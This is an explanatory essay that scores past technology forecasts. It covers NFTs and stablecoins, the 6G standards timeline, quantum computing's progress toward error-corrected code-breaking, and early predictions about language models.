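NFTs became famous in 2021, too late to be listed by name in Gartner's 2019 figures. In March of that year the auction house Christie's sold one by the artist Beeple for $69 million. An NFT's blockchain entry shows who holds the token, but the picture is usually stored on an ordinary server, anyone can copy it, and the buyer usually doesn't get the copyright. The token's value to the buyer therefore depended mostly on whether someone else would want it later.

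NFT owners often struggled to resell what they had bought. One buyer paid $2.9 million in 2021 for an NFT of the first post on Twitter and put it up for sale the next year, when the best initial offer was about $280. In 2023 the website dappGambl looked at some 73,000 NFT collections and found that about 95 percent had a market value of zero. A few well-known collections kept some value. The serious part of the promise was that NFTs would prove ownership, but they changed very little about how people buy art, tickets or houses.

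### Digital dollars

Stablecoins attracted less attention at first but did better. An issuer creates a token for each dollar it receives and promises to return the dollar to anyone who redeems the token. Holders can send the token to anyone with a blockchain address, at any hour and across borders. The total supply was around $5 billion at the end of 2019. By 27 November 2026 it was $283.62 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). Most of it was Tether ($173.55 billion) and USD Coin ($69.14 billion).

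The supply of stablecoins had fallen by 5.55 percent in 30 days, so holders had cashed in about $17 billion more than they had bought. Meanwhile the number of addresses active each month rose by 8.62 percent, to 63.9 million. This is some evidence that people were using stablecoins more while holding fewer of them, but weaker evidence that they were paying for things with them. One person can have many addresses, and an active address may belong to a trader moving money between crypto exchanges.

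The law is further along for stablecoins than for other crypto-assets. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe reserves, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has finished its main rules under the act. They cover reserves, redemption, custody and supervision and take effect on 18 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Rules on money laundering will come separately. EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026) reports that a broader bill for the rest of the crypto market is still pending after a Senate defeat in September.

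### A failed platform or a slow success?

One can read this record as blockchain's failure to become a general platform. In 2019 Gartner expected it to transform most industries. Seven years later its main success is in moving dollars, and even there it is small. The supply of stablecoins is less than 1.5 percent of the more than $20 trillion that Americans keep in bank deposits and similar accounts. The Forum's 2015 report listed cutting out financial institutions among blockchain's benefits, but stablecoins still depend on such institutions, because anyone who holds a Tether token is trusting a company to have the dollar. PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Are Becoming Commodities. The Infrastructure Around Them Isn't* (2026) describes JPMorgan, the Singaporean bank DBS and the card network Visa building faster settlement services while they compete to keep control of deposits and customers.

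The other reading is that blockchain found a use that forecasters missed, though this is only partly true of Gartner. Its full 2019 report was for paying clients, but according to a summary on the website Invest in Blockchain, Gartner expected digital cash to provide nearly a quarter of blockchain's total value. The summary's examples were JPMorgan's own coin and one that Facebook was planning. Facebook's coin never launched, and the coins that grew were Tether and USD Coin, which already existed.

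The two readings differ on whether stablecoins need a blockchain. PayPal has moved dollars between strangers for decades using ordinary databases. Defenders would answer that PayPal decides who may have an account and where, whereas almost anyone with a phone can receive a stablecoin, including someone in a country with high inflation and bad banks. That is a real advantage for those people, and a shared ledger is worthwhile in their situation because they have no one they trust to keep the records. But nobody has a good count of how many stablecoin holders are in that position and how many are traders.

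The vague phrase "business value" will make the forecast hard to judge again in 2030. A quarter of $3.1 trillion is about $775 billion. The supply of stablecoins, one measure of digital cash, would have to grow by about 29 percent a year from here to reach that amount, which is quite possible. The interest that issuers earn, another measure, would have to grow nearly seventyfold.

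## Is 6G on schedule?

6G is on schedule so far. Forecasters in 2020 to 2022 mostly expected commercial 6G around 2030, and the organizations that design mobile networks are working to a timetable that ends around then. The forecasts of what people would do with 6G look much worse, as does the best-known forecast of what 5G would be worth.

### How a mobile generation gets made

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, first publishes a framework describing in general terms what the next generation of mobile networks is for. It then sets minimum performance requirements and test methods. Companies submit radio system designs, and ITU evaluates them and publishes specifications for those that pass. ITU's *IMT towards 2030 and beyond (IMT-2030)* confirms that 6G is going through the same process as 3G, 4G and 5G.

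Most of the engineering happens in 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organizations. Engineers from network operators, equipment makers and chip companies meet there to write specifications, which they issue in numbered packages called releases. Near the end of a release they "freeze" it in steps, first the list of functions and last the format of the messages between phones and base stations. After the last freeze, a chip company can finish a design without worrying that the specifications will change.

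A new generation also needs radio frequencies, which governments agree on at a World Radiocommunication Conference, held about every four years. National regulators then license the frequencies to operators, often by auction. The operators install equipment while phone makers release handsets.

The table sets ITU's dates for earlier generations, from ITU's *IMT Family History* (2023), beside early commercial launches.

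| Generation | ITU performance requirements | ITU radio specifications | Early commercial launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G | 1997 | May 2000 | October 2001 (Japan) |
| 4G | 2008 | January 2012 | December 2009 (Norway and Sweden) |
| 5G | 2017 | February 2021 | December 2018 (South Korea and US) |
| 6G | 2026 (draft) | early 2030 (planned) | 2030 (expected) |

Generations have arrived about eight to nearly twelve years apart, depending on the column, so "every ten years" is a fair summary. Operators launched 4G and 5G about two years before ITU published its specifications, because they needed only 3GPP's work to start selling. 3GPP's timetable is therefore the better guide to when 6G will launch.

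### Where the work stands in December 2026

ITU agreed on its 6G timeline in June 2022 and has kept to it. It published the framework in 2023. In February 2026 its experts agreed on 20 performance requirements, seven of them new, and sent them for formal approval at a meeting scheduled for 1 December, according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). Companies can submit their first formal proposals in February 2027, and ITU plans to finish the detailed specifications in early 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026).

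3GPP is still studying options under Release 20, and Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications. Qualcomm (2026), which designs phone chips, lists the dates that 3GPP agreed in June: approval of the scope of the 6G radio in March 2027, functional freezes in September and December 2028, and the final freeze in March 2029. Jain (2024), in *Rel-20 Planning and Progress in TSG SA*, had projected the same month for the final freeze, so that date didn't slip in the year and a half between.

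The next spectrum conference meets in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027. Governments will consider three ranges for mobile networks there: 4.4 to 4.8 gigahertz (GHz), 7.125 to 8.4 GHz and 14.8 to 15.35 GHz (ITU, 2025). Existing users of these frequencies will want protection, so the conference may approve only part of the three ranges.

The least settled question is how operators will move from 5G to 6G. In June 2026 a 3GPP chairman said "no decisions were possible" on this, according to *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026). Operators would prefer to let 5G and 6G phones share frequencies through equipment they already own. On 1 December their alliance, NGMN, reported that equipment makers still hadn't given it enough evidence to show whether this would work well on installed radios, and at what cost. 3GPP will discuss the subject again in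 Boston from 7 to 10 December.

Even so, the 2030 date looks sound. 3GPP froze the message formats for the first version of 5G in March 2018. Commercial service began nine months later, and service on ordinary phones began after thirteen. If 6G's message formats are frozen in March 2029, the same delays would put the first commercial service in December 2029 and service on ordinary phones in April 2030. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* also gives 2030 for the first commercial systems, though Ericsson sells these systems and so isn't neutral.

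### Scoring the dates

In a July 2020 white paper, Samsung expected that the 6G standard could be complete and the first commercial service could begin "as early as 2028", with mass commercialization around 2030. Adding ten years to the 5G launches of December 2018 also gives 2028. That now looks slightly early, since 3GPP won't finish the standard until March 2029. An operator could still launch in 2028 with an unfinished version, as Verizon did in October 2018 when it sold 5G home internet built to its own specification. Fierce Network's *6G begins take-off, as 3GPP starts radio and system study* predicts that at least a few operators will "jump the gun" again.

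Mass service around 2030 is less likely. 5G took about four years from its first launches to reach a billion subscriptions, and a similar pace would put 6G's first billion in about 2034. Samsung didn't say what it meant by "mass", so fewer than a billion subscriptions could count.

Pekka Lundmark, then Nokia's chief executive, told a Davos panel in May 2022 that 6G would reach the market around 2030 (Bradbury, *6G will hit the market around 2030*). His date and Samsung's date of 2028 are both *not yet due*. Lundmark's is on track. Samsung's will probably be a near miss, unless its wording, "as early as", is read as allowing for a later launch.

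Marketing could make it hard to judge whether 6G has arrived on schedule. Around the start of 2019, AT&T displayed a "5G E" symbol on phones using an improved 4G network. A sensible resolution criterion for 6G would therefore require a paid service, open to the public, that follows 3GPP's Release 21.

### Scoring the uses

Lundmark also predicted that by 2030 the smartphone "as we know it today" would definitely no longer be the most common interface. According to Silicon UK's *Nokia CEO Predicts 2030 Arrival For 6G, But Not On Smartphone*, he was answering a question about smart glasses and other devices worn on the face, and he added that many of these things would be "built directly into our bodies".

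Lundmark's claim about smartphones is *not yet due* either, but it is far off track. Smart glasses are the strongest candidate to replace the phone. Meta sold about 7 million pairs in 2025, while phone makers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. To match that in 2030, sales of glasses would have to multiply by about 2.8 every year for five years. Even then, most people would still own a phone, and Meta's glasses rely on one for many of their functions. Lundmark's audience was asking about glasses, though his defenders could argue that a phone running an AI agent in 2030 might not be the 2022 smartphone he meant by "as we know it today".

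The claims about speed were also too high. Lundmark said networks would have to be 100 to 1,000 times faster to carry the metaverse. Samsung wanted a peak rate of 1,000 gigabits per second, 50 times the 20 gigabits that ITU required of 5G. ITU's 2023 framework gives example peak rates of 50 to 200 gigabits per second, at most ten times the 5G requirement.

Samsung's target of 1,000 gigabits per second would be hard to reach in the three frequency ranges on the Shanghai agenda, which add up to 2.225 GHz. A link's data rate is its bandwidth multiplied by the number of bits it carries each second per hertz. Even if one user had all three ranges, the target would require about 450 bits per second per hertz, and ITU's peak requirement for 5G was 30. Much higher frequencies have more bandwidth available, which is why researchers wanted them for 6G, but their signals are weak and cover little ground.

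Nokia itself no longer presents speed as 6G's main feature. Peter Merz, who helps shape the company's network technology, told ISPreview, a British broadband news site, that 6G's "defining feature isn't raw throughput" but intelligence and efficiency. That is a sensible aim, but people outside the industry would not notice if 6G failed to achieve it.

One new use, sensing, does look promising. A network can detect objects by analyzing the radio signals that bounce off them, and ITU includes this among its six usage scenarios for 6G. Ericsson has already used 5G equipment to track drones in live demonstrations in Texas and Finland, and plans small commercial pilots in 2027, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. If sensing becomes a good business, 6G's promoters can cite it as a success, although customers will have first bought it on 5G.

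### What was 5G worth?

Nobody has earned anything from 6G yet, so 5G is the best test of claims about its value. In a November 2019 study for Qualcomm, the research firm IHS Markit forecast that 5G would enable $13.2 trillion of global economic output in 2035. That was about $1 trillion more than its first estimate, made in 2017, although hardly anyone had used 5G in the meantime.

"Output" in that sentence means gross output, the sum of all sales, including sales between companies. If a miller sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, gross output rises by $4 but GDP by only $3. "Enable" is as loose as in the blockchain forecasts, since no statistical office records how much of a factory's sales are due to its 5G network.

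Mobile operators worldwide took in a little over $1 trillion in 2019 and about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to estimates by their trade body, the GSMA. US consumer prices rose by about 19 percent over those four years, so adjusted for US inflation, operators' revenue was lower after 5G arrived than before. Operators also had to buy frequencies for 5G, and bids in a single US auction that ended in early 2021 totaled $81 billion.

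5G had nearly 3 billion subscriptions by the end of 2025, but most customers pay roughly what they paid for 4G. The clearest exception is home internet over 5G, which has gained more than 10 million customers in the United States. Much of its revenue would otherwise have gone to cable companies.

Operators' flat revenue counts against IHS Markit's $13.2 trillion forecast, because companies that were gaining trillions from 5G would presumably pay more for it. But flat revenue can't refute the forecast, which didn't measure operators' income. If customers get much more data for the same price, they gain and the operator doesn't, and a hospital or factory may gain more than either.

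Ericsson offers a technical reason for the disappointment. Most operators began by adding 5G radios to their existing 4G core network, the central system that connects calls and data. This was quicker, but it held back the more advanced features, which need a 5G core. Factories are among the customers who wanted those features, and IHS Markit expected manufacturing to gain more than any other industry. If Ericsson is right, the value is only delayed, but its critics would say that demand was never there. The sales figures fit both explanations, so the growth of 5G in factories over the next few years would be better evidence.

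The $13.2 trillion forecast is *not yet due*, and it may never be possible to score. The total credited to 5G can rise toward the forecast without anyone gaining. As operators switch off older networks, their existing business becomes 5G business, and an analyst in 2035 could credit 5G with nearly everything people buy over a phone. The useful number is how much more the world produces with 5G than it would have with 4G, and nobody is collecting it.

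### Why the dates were easier

The people who forecast 6G's date largely control it. Nokia, Samsung, Ericsson and Qualcomm all send engineers to 3GPP, and the ITU put the target year in 6G's official name, IMT-2030.

They also control what counts as 6G. If a feature isn't ready, 3GPP can leave it for a later release and keep the date. The 6G agreed so far resembles 5G in many ways. Engineers have chosen the same basic waveform for the signal from mast to phone, will largely reuse 5G's error-correcting codes, and have designed a very similar frame structure. These similarities make it easier for 5G and 6G to share frequencies, but they also make the 2030 date more likely to be met than it would be for a wholly new system.

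Finally, a first launch needs only one willing operator. South Korea's three operators brought their 5G phone launch forward to the night of 3 April 2019 to beat Verizon, and SK Telecom's first customers were a few celebrities.

Controlling a project isn't enough to keep it on schedule, though. The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) controlled its own blockchain project and still missed every date. Mobile engineers have an advantage over ASX because they have been through the same process several times with similar technology. Quantum computing companies, which also publish roadmaps, are in between because they control their own chips but are building something nobody has built before.

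How a network is used depends on people who never committed to the industry's roadmap. In 2015, ITU listed connecting huge numbers of cheap sensors as one of the three main uses for 5G. The industry completed every step it had planned for 5G's arrival, but Ericsson says that networks still use 4G to connect these sensors, and that 6G is the first generation since 4G to be designed for this use from the start.

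Operators' plans for 6G are modest. In *ITU-R Framework for IMT-2030*, NGMN asks for new services that meet customers' needs and for networks that are simpler to run. NGMN expects a software update to bring "minimum basic" 6G to radios installed before the end of 2026, where feasible. In many places, 6G may arrive around 2030 as an update to a 5G mast, which would make Lundmark's date right.

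## How far has quantum computing come?

Quantum computers have improved a great deal since 2019. IBM published the best-known plan for building them and met every date in it. But the machines still have very little practical use outside research on quantum computing. The forecasts that failed were mostly about how soon the machines would be useful and how much money they would make.

### Why a useful machine needs logical qubits

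A quantum program adjusts many qubits together so that the paths to wrong answers cancel out and the paths to the right answer reinforce one another. Heat, stray electric fields and imprecise control signals disturb this process, and on a good machine roughly one operation in a thousand goes wrong. A short program can still succeed at that error rate, but a machine without error correction would fail almost at once on a program long enough to break RSA-2048. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that this would take about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation.

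An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. An unknown qubit cannot be copied, so engineers spread the information in one logical qubit across many physical ones. Extra qubits repeatedly check whether small groups of neighboring qubits are still consistent. These checks reveal errors without revealing the stored value, which measuring the qubits directly would destroy. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, works out which errors most likely caused the failed checks.

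In the surface code, the most widely studied scheme, the qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbors. Its size is the code distance *d*, the smallest number of errors that can change the stored value without tripping any check. A patch of distance 7 needs 2*d*² − 1 = 97 physical qubits. The decoder can repair any three errors, so it takes at least four to defeat it, or (*d* + 1)/2 in general. If each error has probability *p*, the chance of that many together shrinks roughly as *p* to the power (*d* + 1)/2. However, a bigger patch has more places where errors can occur. Putting the two effects together gives the rule for the logical error rate *p_L*:

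*p_L* ∝ (*p*/*p_th*)^((*d*+1)/2)

Here *p_th* is the threshold, the physical error rate at which adding qubits stops helping. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put it between about 0.5 and 1.1 percent per operation. The table takes it as 1 percent and works out the right-hand side of the rule for a machine below the threshold and a machine above it. (To get an actual error rate, multiply by a constant that depends on the hardware.)

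| Code distance | Physical qubits | Physical error rate 0.1% | Physical error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 5 | 49 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 7 | 97 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| 25 | 1,249 | 0.0000000000001 | 8,192 |

Each increase of two in the distance cuts errors tenfold on the better machine and doubles them on the worse one. The rule is accurate only below the threshold, so the last column correctly shows that errors grow, but not how fast. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls encoding "self defeating" above the threshold. Being just below the threshold doesn't help much either. At a physical error rate of 0.9 percent, going from 17 qubits to 1,249 would cut errors only about threefold.

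### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had done in 200 seconds a job that would take the world's most powerful supercomputer about 10,000 years. It called this "quantum supremacy". The job was to run a random sequence of operations and read out a string of 53 zeros and ones, a million times. Some strings come up more often than others, and an ordinary computer has to calculate the odds to reproduce the pattern. The strings had no practical use, but Google chose the task because it is easy for a quantum chip and very hard for ordinary computers.

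IBM objected at once. A full description of 53 qubits takes about nine quadrillion numbers, and Google had assumed that these wouldn't fit in the supercomputer's working memory. IBM's *On "quantum supremacy"* estimated that the simulation would take 2.5 days if the supercomputer also used its hard disks, but IBM didn't run it.

Other groups then found much better methods. Alibaba's *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) estimated that the task would take under 20 days without the disks IBM's method needed. The method in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021) took about 15 hours on 512 graphics chips. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024), Zhao, Zhong and colleagues used 1,432 graphics chips to produce three million samples in 86.4 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the field,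 this is widely regarded as the first strong refutation of Google's claim.

Sycamore's errors made it easier to imitate. Its fidelity was only about 0.2 percent, so nearly all of its output was noise, and Zhao and colleagues only had to match that fidelity. They did so by performing 0.03 percent of the full calculation and then selecting the most likely strings. Sycamore still used less electricity, 4.3 kilowatt-hours compared with 13.7 for their method.

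The 10,000-year figure is rated *missed* because it was too high by a factor of more than a billion. The supremacy claim is rated *partly met*. For several years no ordinary computer matched the chip on speed and quality together, which is one fair reading of "supremacy", but the lead was due as much to weak classical methods as to the chip.

Google repeated the experiment in 2023 with 67 qubits and again estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same task, this time using a newer supercomputer for the comparison. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) notes that Google's own estimate falls to 12 years if the supercomputer can use secondary storage, which IBM said Google had overlooked in its first estimate.

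IBM has since changed its position. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a quantum computer had taken 15 minutes to complete a sampling task that would take leading classical methods an infeasible time (IBM 2026). IBM's director of research said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". The experiment improves on Google's in an important way because its circuits have a structure that exposes errors, so the team could put a lower limit on how faithfully the machine had run. This matters because the answers to sampling tasks get harder to check as the tasks get harder. The result is good evidence that quantum computers can now beat ordinary ones, though still only at sampling.

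### Two roadmaps

IBM's 2020 roadmap is easier to judge. IBM unveiled all three promised chips on time, ending with the 1,121-qubit Condor, so the verdict is *met*.

This mattered less than it seemed to because of the surface-code rule. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 uses 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use, so even the largest chip has too few to make one. IBM's next important chip, Heron, had only 133 qubits but lower error rates. IBM had learned that qubit quality was the bottleneck, which a forecast of qubit counts couldn't show.

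Google set a more ambitious target in May 2021, when it said it aimed to build a useful, error-corrected quantum computer by 2029 and spoke of a million physical qubits. The verdict is *not yet due*. Willow, Google's 2024 chip, had 105 qubits. To reach a million in five years, Google would have to multiply that number by more than six every year, with new qubits at least as good as the old ones. The qubit count of IBM's three chips grew about threefold a year, with no requirement to maintain quality. If 100,000 qubits were enough, Google would still need nearly fourfold growth a year, faster than IBM managed.

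Google didn't define "useful", so it could also meet the target with a much smaller machine that does one scientific calculation well.

### Logical qubits since 2024

Google's Willow chip was the breakthrough in error correction. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google made logical qubits of increasing size on the chip and found that each increase of two in the code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. Until then, the idea that adding qubits would reduce errors in the surface code had been mostly theoretical.

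Two years later, the company Quantinuum did far better on Helios, a machine whose qubits are charged atoms. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a relative of the surface code that follows the same rule, and each step cut errors about twelvefold.

How much does that matter? Gidney's code-breaking design involves up to 1,600 logical qubits, running for 12 hours at a million rounds of checks per second. That is about 7 × 10¹³ chances for an error, so he aims for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves a 93 percent chance that a run has none. Continuing each machine's trend in a straight line to that target gives very different bills:

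| | Willow, 2024 | Helios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits at distance 7 | 101 | 73 |
| Logical error rate per round | 0.143% | 0.0005% |
| Reduction in errors per step | 2.14 times | 12 times |
| Distance needed for 10⁻¹⁵ | 81 | 25 |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit at that distance | about 13,000 | about 940 |

These are long extrapolations. The Helios figure at distance 7 rests on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. The team also decoded the results after the experiment instead of during it. Google found that a burst of correlated errors struck simpler codes on Willow about once an hour, or once in three billion rounds. No patch size will reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ unless engineers remove such bursts.

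Helios is also slow. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, identifies speed as its main constraint now. Willow completes a round of checks in 1.1 microseconds, while Helios takes milliseconds. Gidney's calculation lasts about five days at Willow's pace, and a slowdown of a thousand would turn that into almost 14 years. (A machine built from ions would probably organize the work differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

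A third approach traps uncharged atoms with lasers. Such experiments have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 atoms at about half the threshold error rate, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

Companies often announce larger numbers of logical qubits than these, but some of those qubits can detect errors without being able to correct them. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, looks at a machine with 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its code has distance 2, so it can detect an error but can't tell where the error is, and the usual remedy is to discard the run. If each step had a 1 percent chance of a detected error, about 37 percent of 100-step runs would survive, but only one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps. Detection is a reasonable way to get more out of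 small machines, but it won't make programs with billions of steps practical.

### The shrinking code-breaker

RSA encryption is secure only if it is hard to find the two prime factors of a huge number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this efficiently, and researchers have been estimating how large that computer would need to be ever since. In 2010 they estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take around a billion physical qubits.

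Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, brought it down to 20 million. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut his own estimate to under one million, with exactly the same assumptions about the hardware. All of the improvement came from better mathematics and better layout. He used approximate arithmetic to reduce the logical qubits from more than 6,000 to about 1,400, and packed the idle ones more tightly. The final count is simple addition:

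- 1,280 idle logical qubits at 430 physical qubits each: 550,400
- 131 active logical qubits at 1,352 each: 177,112
- space for the calculation itself: 170,352

The total is 897,864 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million to be safe. He wrote that he saw no way to cut it by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware.

Others have changed the assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reaches 100,000 qubits with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires connections between distant qubits. Cain and colleagues use similar codes on atoms, which lasers can move. Their smallest designs have 11,000 to 14,000 atoms but would take years to break RSA-2048, so the table lists their faster design. The French company Alice & Bob is pursuing "cat qubits", whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled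 on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 of them would be enough.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | The same |
| February 2026 | 100,000 | about a month | Each qubit connected to ten others |
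| March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits that flip about once a century |

Nobody has built the hardware in the last three rows. Pappalardo and colleagues concede that a flip time of a century is far beyond anything measured, and estimate that an hour would be enough if the machine had about 45,000 qubits. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a plain grid of half a million qubits is probably easier to build than a smaller machine with exotic wiring. Such a grid could, in minutes, break the 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography that protects bitcoin. Google withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they work, but an independent team published a comparable construction in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography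 in industrial applications* (2026).

Most of the small machines would take longer than the 24 hours allowed in the Global Risk Institute's expert survey. Gidney's needs about five days and Alice & Bob's needs three, although Alice & Bob's could finish in 1.25 hours with about 611,000 cat qubits. The fall from 20 million to 22,593 qubits therefore exaggerates how much closer the event in the survey has come.

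The experts' 2022 odds, 6 percent within five years and 27 percent within ten, are both *not yet due*. The first window closes at the end of 2027, and a low probability looks right so far, since Cain and colleagues put the most advanced processors at a few hundred qubits at most. The ten-year figure now seems too low. The experts gave it when the standard estimate was 20 million qubits, and knowing that this requirement would fall at least twentyfold in three years should have been enough to raise their odds.

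### An attack on the replacement

The US standards agency, NIST, has already approved replacements for RSA. Most of them rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Given a spot near one of the points, finding the nearest point is very hard, and as far as anyone knew, it was hard even for a quantum computer. To keep the keys short, the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose points follow an extra repeating pattern. Chrome, Safari and Signal already use ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

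On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits the pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, describes the algorithm's running time as "quasi-polynomial". For a lattice with a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If the algorithm took exactly *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, compared with a rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

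A real attack would take far more operations than in that example. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The older attacks therefore remain better, though they are also infeasible. Stronger versions of the standards add components but keep *n* at 256, whereas the new algorithm's advantage comes when *n* grows.

The result doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, improve on known attacks by ordinary computers, or apply to unstructured lattices. CIRG thinks Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. It expects the attack to improve, but still advises moving away from RSA, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The result is awkward for forecasters because a possible new target for a machine that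 doesn't exist yet appeared in a single day, with no change in hardware.

### What the machines earn

The consultancy BCG forecast in 2021 that quantum computing would create $450 billion to $850 billion of value within 15 to 30 years. That forecast is *not yet due*. BCG also wrote that $5 billion to $10 billion could start to reach users and providers within three to five years if the technology grew as fast as leading vendors promised. IBM's chips did grow as fast as promised, but BCG acknowledged in 2024 that the early value hadn't arrived, and the five years ended in July 2026. That forecast is *missed*, although BCG said only that this "could" happen.

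McKinsey estimated that quantum computing companies had $650 million to $750 million in revenue in 2024 and would pass $1 billion in 2025. Much of that money comes from governments, laboratories and large companies that want to learn what the machines can do, so it reflects the buyers' curiosity and caution more than the machines' usefulness.

Quantum computers have a few possible uses. In 2025 a team from JPMorgan and Quantinuum used random sampling to produce random numbers that a customer can verify are newly generated. Companies have also tried quantum computers on scheduling and financial problems, usually without showing that the machines do better than a good program on an ordinary computer.

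Optimists can point out that nobody should have expected much revenue before error correction worked. It began to work in 2024, and since then the best logical error rate has fallen nearly 300-fold and the estimated size of the machine needed to break RSA has shrunk. On this view, quantum computers will become useful suddenly, when they improve enough to meet the falling requirements.

Skeptics reply that classical methods are improving too. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) counts several groups whose methods are ten orders of magnitude faster than the one Google used in 2019, and classical methods could also catch up on any proposed business use. In three decades, no one has found a classical method that matches Shor's algorithm, so code-breaking is the most likely area for a quantum advantage, but few customers would buy it.

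Chemistry is a better test of quantum computers than sampling records. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) uses chemistry and code-breaking as its two benchmarks. For chemistry, the benchmark is molecules with roughly 50 strongly interacting electron orbitals, which ordinary computers can't handle. If a quantum computer calculated the behavior of such a molecule, and a chemist used the answer to find a better catalyst, that would persuade more skeptics than another sampling record.

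## Who foresaw the rise of language models?

A few people made written predictions that anticipated much of the rise of language models. Analysts included the technology in their lists but featured others more prominently. Most academic experts expected slower progress than occurred. The best-known skeptics were right about many of the systems' faults but underestimated how far the systems would advance.

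A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could continue a news story for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, such as three English words with their French translations, without further training. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a smaller advance. OpenAI had used people's ratings to train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and offered it to the public in a free chat window.

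### What the analysts had on their lists

Gartner publishes its hype cycle for emerging technologies every August. The 2019 list had no language models. The 2020 list came out less than three months after GPT-3 and had 30 technologies, chosen from more than 1,700 (Gartner, 2020). It included generative AI in a group of nine AI techniques, but the headline featured other entries, including social distancing technologies and biodegradable sensors. Gartner expected most of the 30 to take more than five years to reach mainstream use.

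A year later Gartner (2021) did put generative AI in its headline, next to NFTs and quantum machine learning. But in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Gartner (2022) led with the metaverse, "super apps" and Web3, a plan to rebuild online services on blockchains. The list also included language models, under the broader name "foundation models", according to BigDATAwire's *Data Observability, Metaverse Land on Gartner's Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2022). However, a list of 25 or 30 technologies will often include the next big one, and the 2022 list gave clients little reason to bet on foundation models over the metaverse.

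Gartner's ideas about data were further off. In its separate hype cycle for AI, Gartner (2021) named "small and wide data" as one of four trends driving the field, meaning methods that get by with little data or combine many kinds of it. It had also forecast that 70 percent of organizations would shift their focus from big data to small and wide data by 2025. ChatGPT came from the opposite approach. (Nobody measures what organizations focus on, so the forecast has no verdict.)

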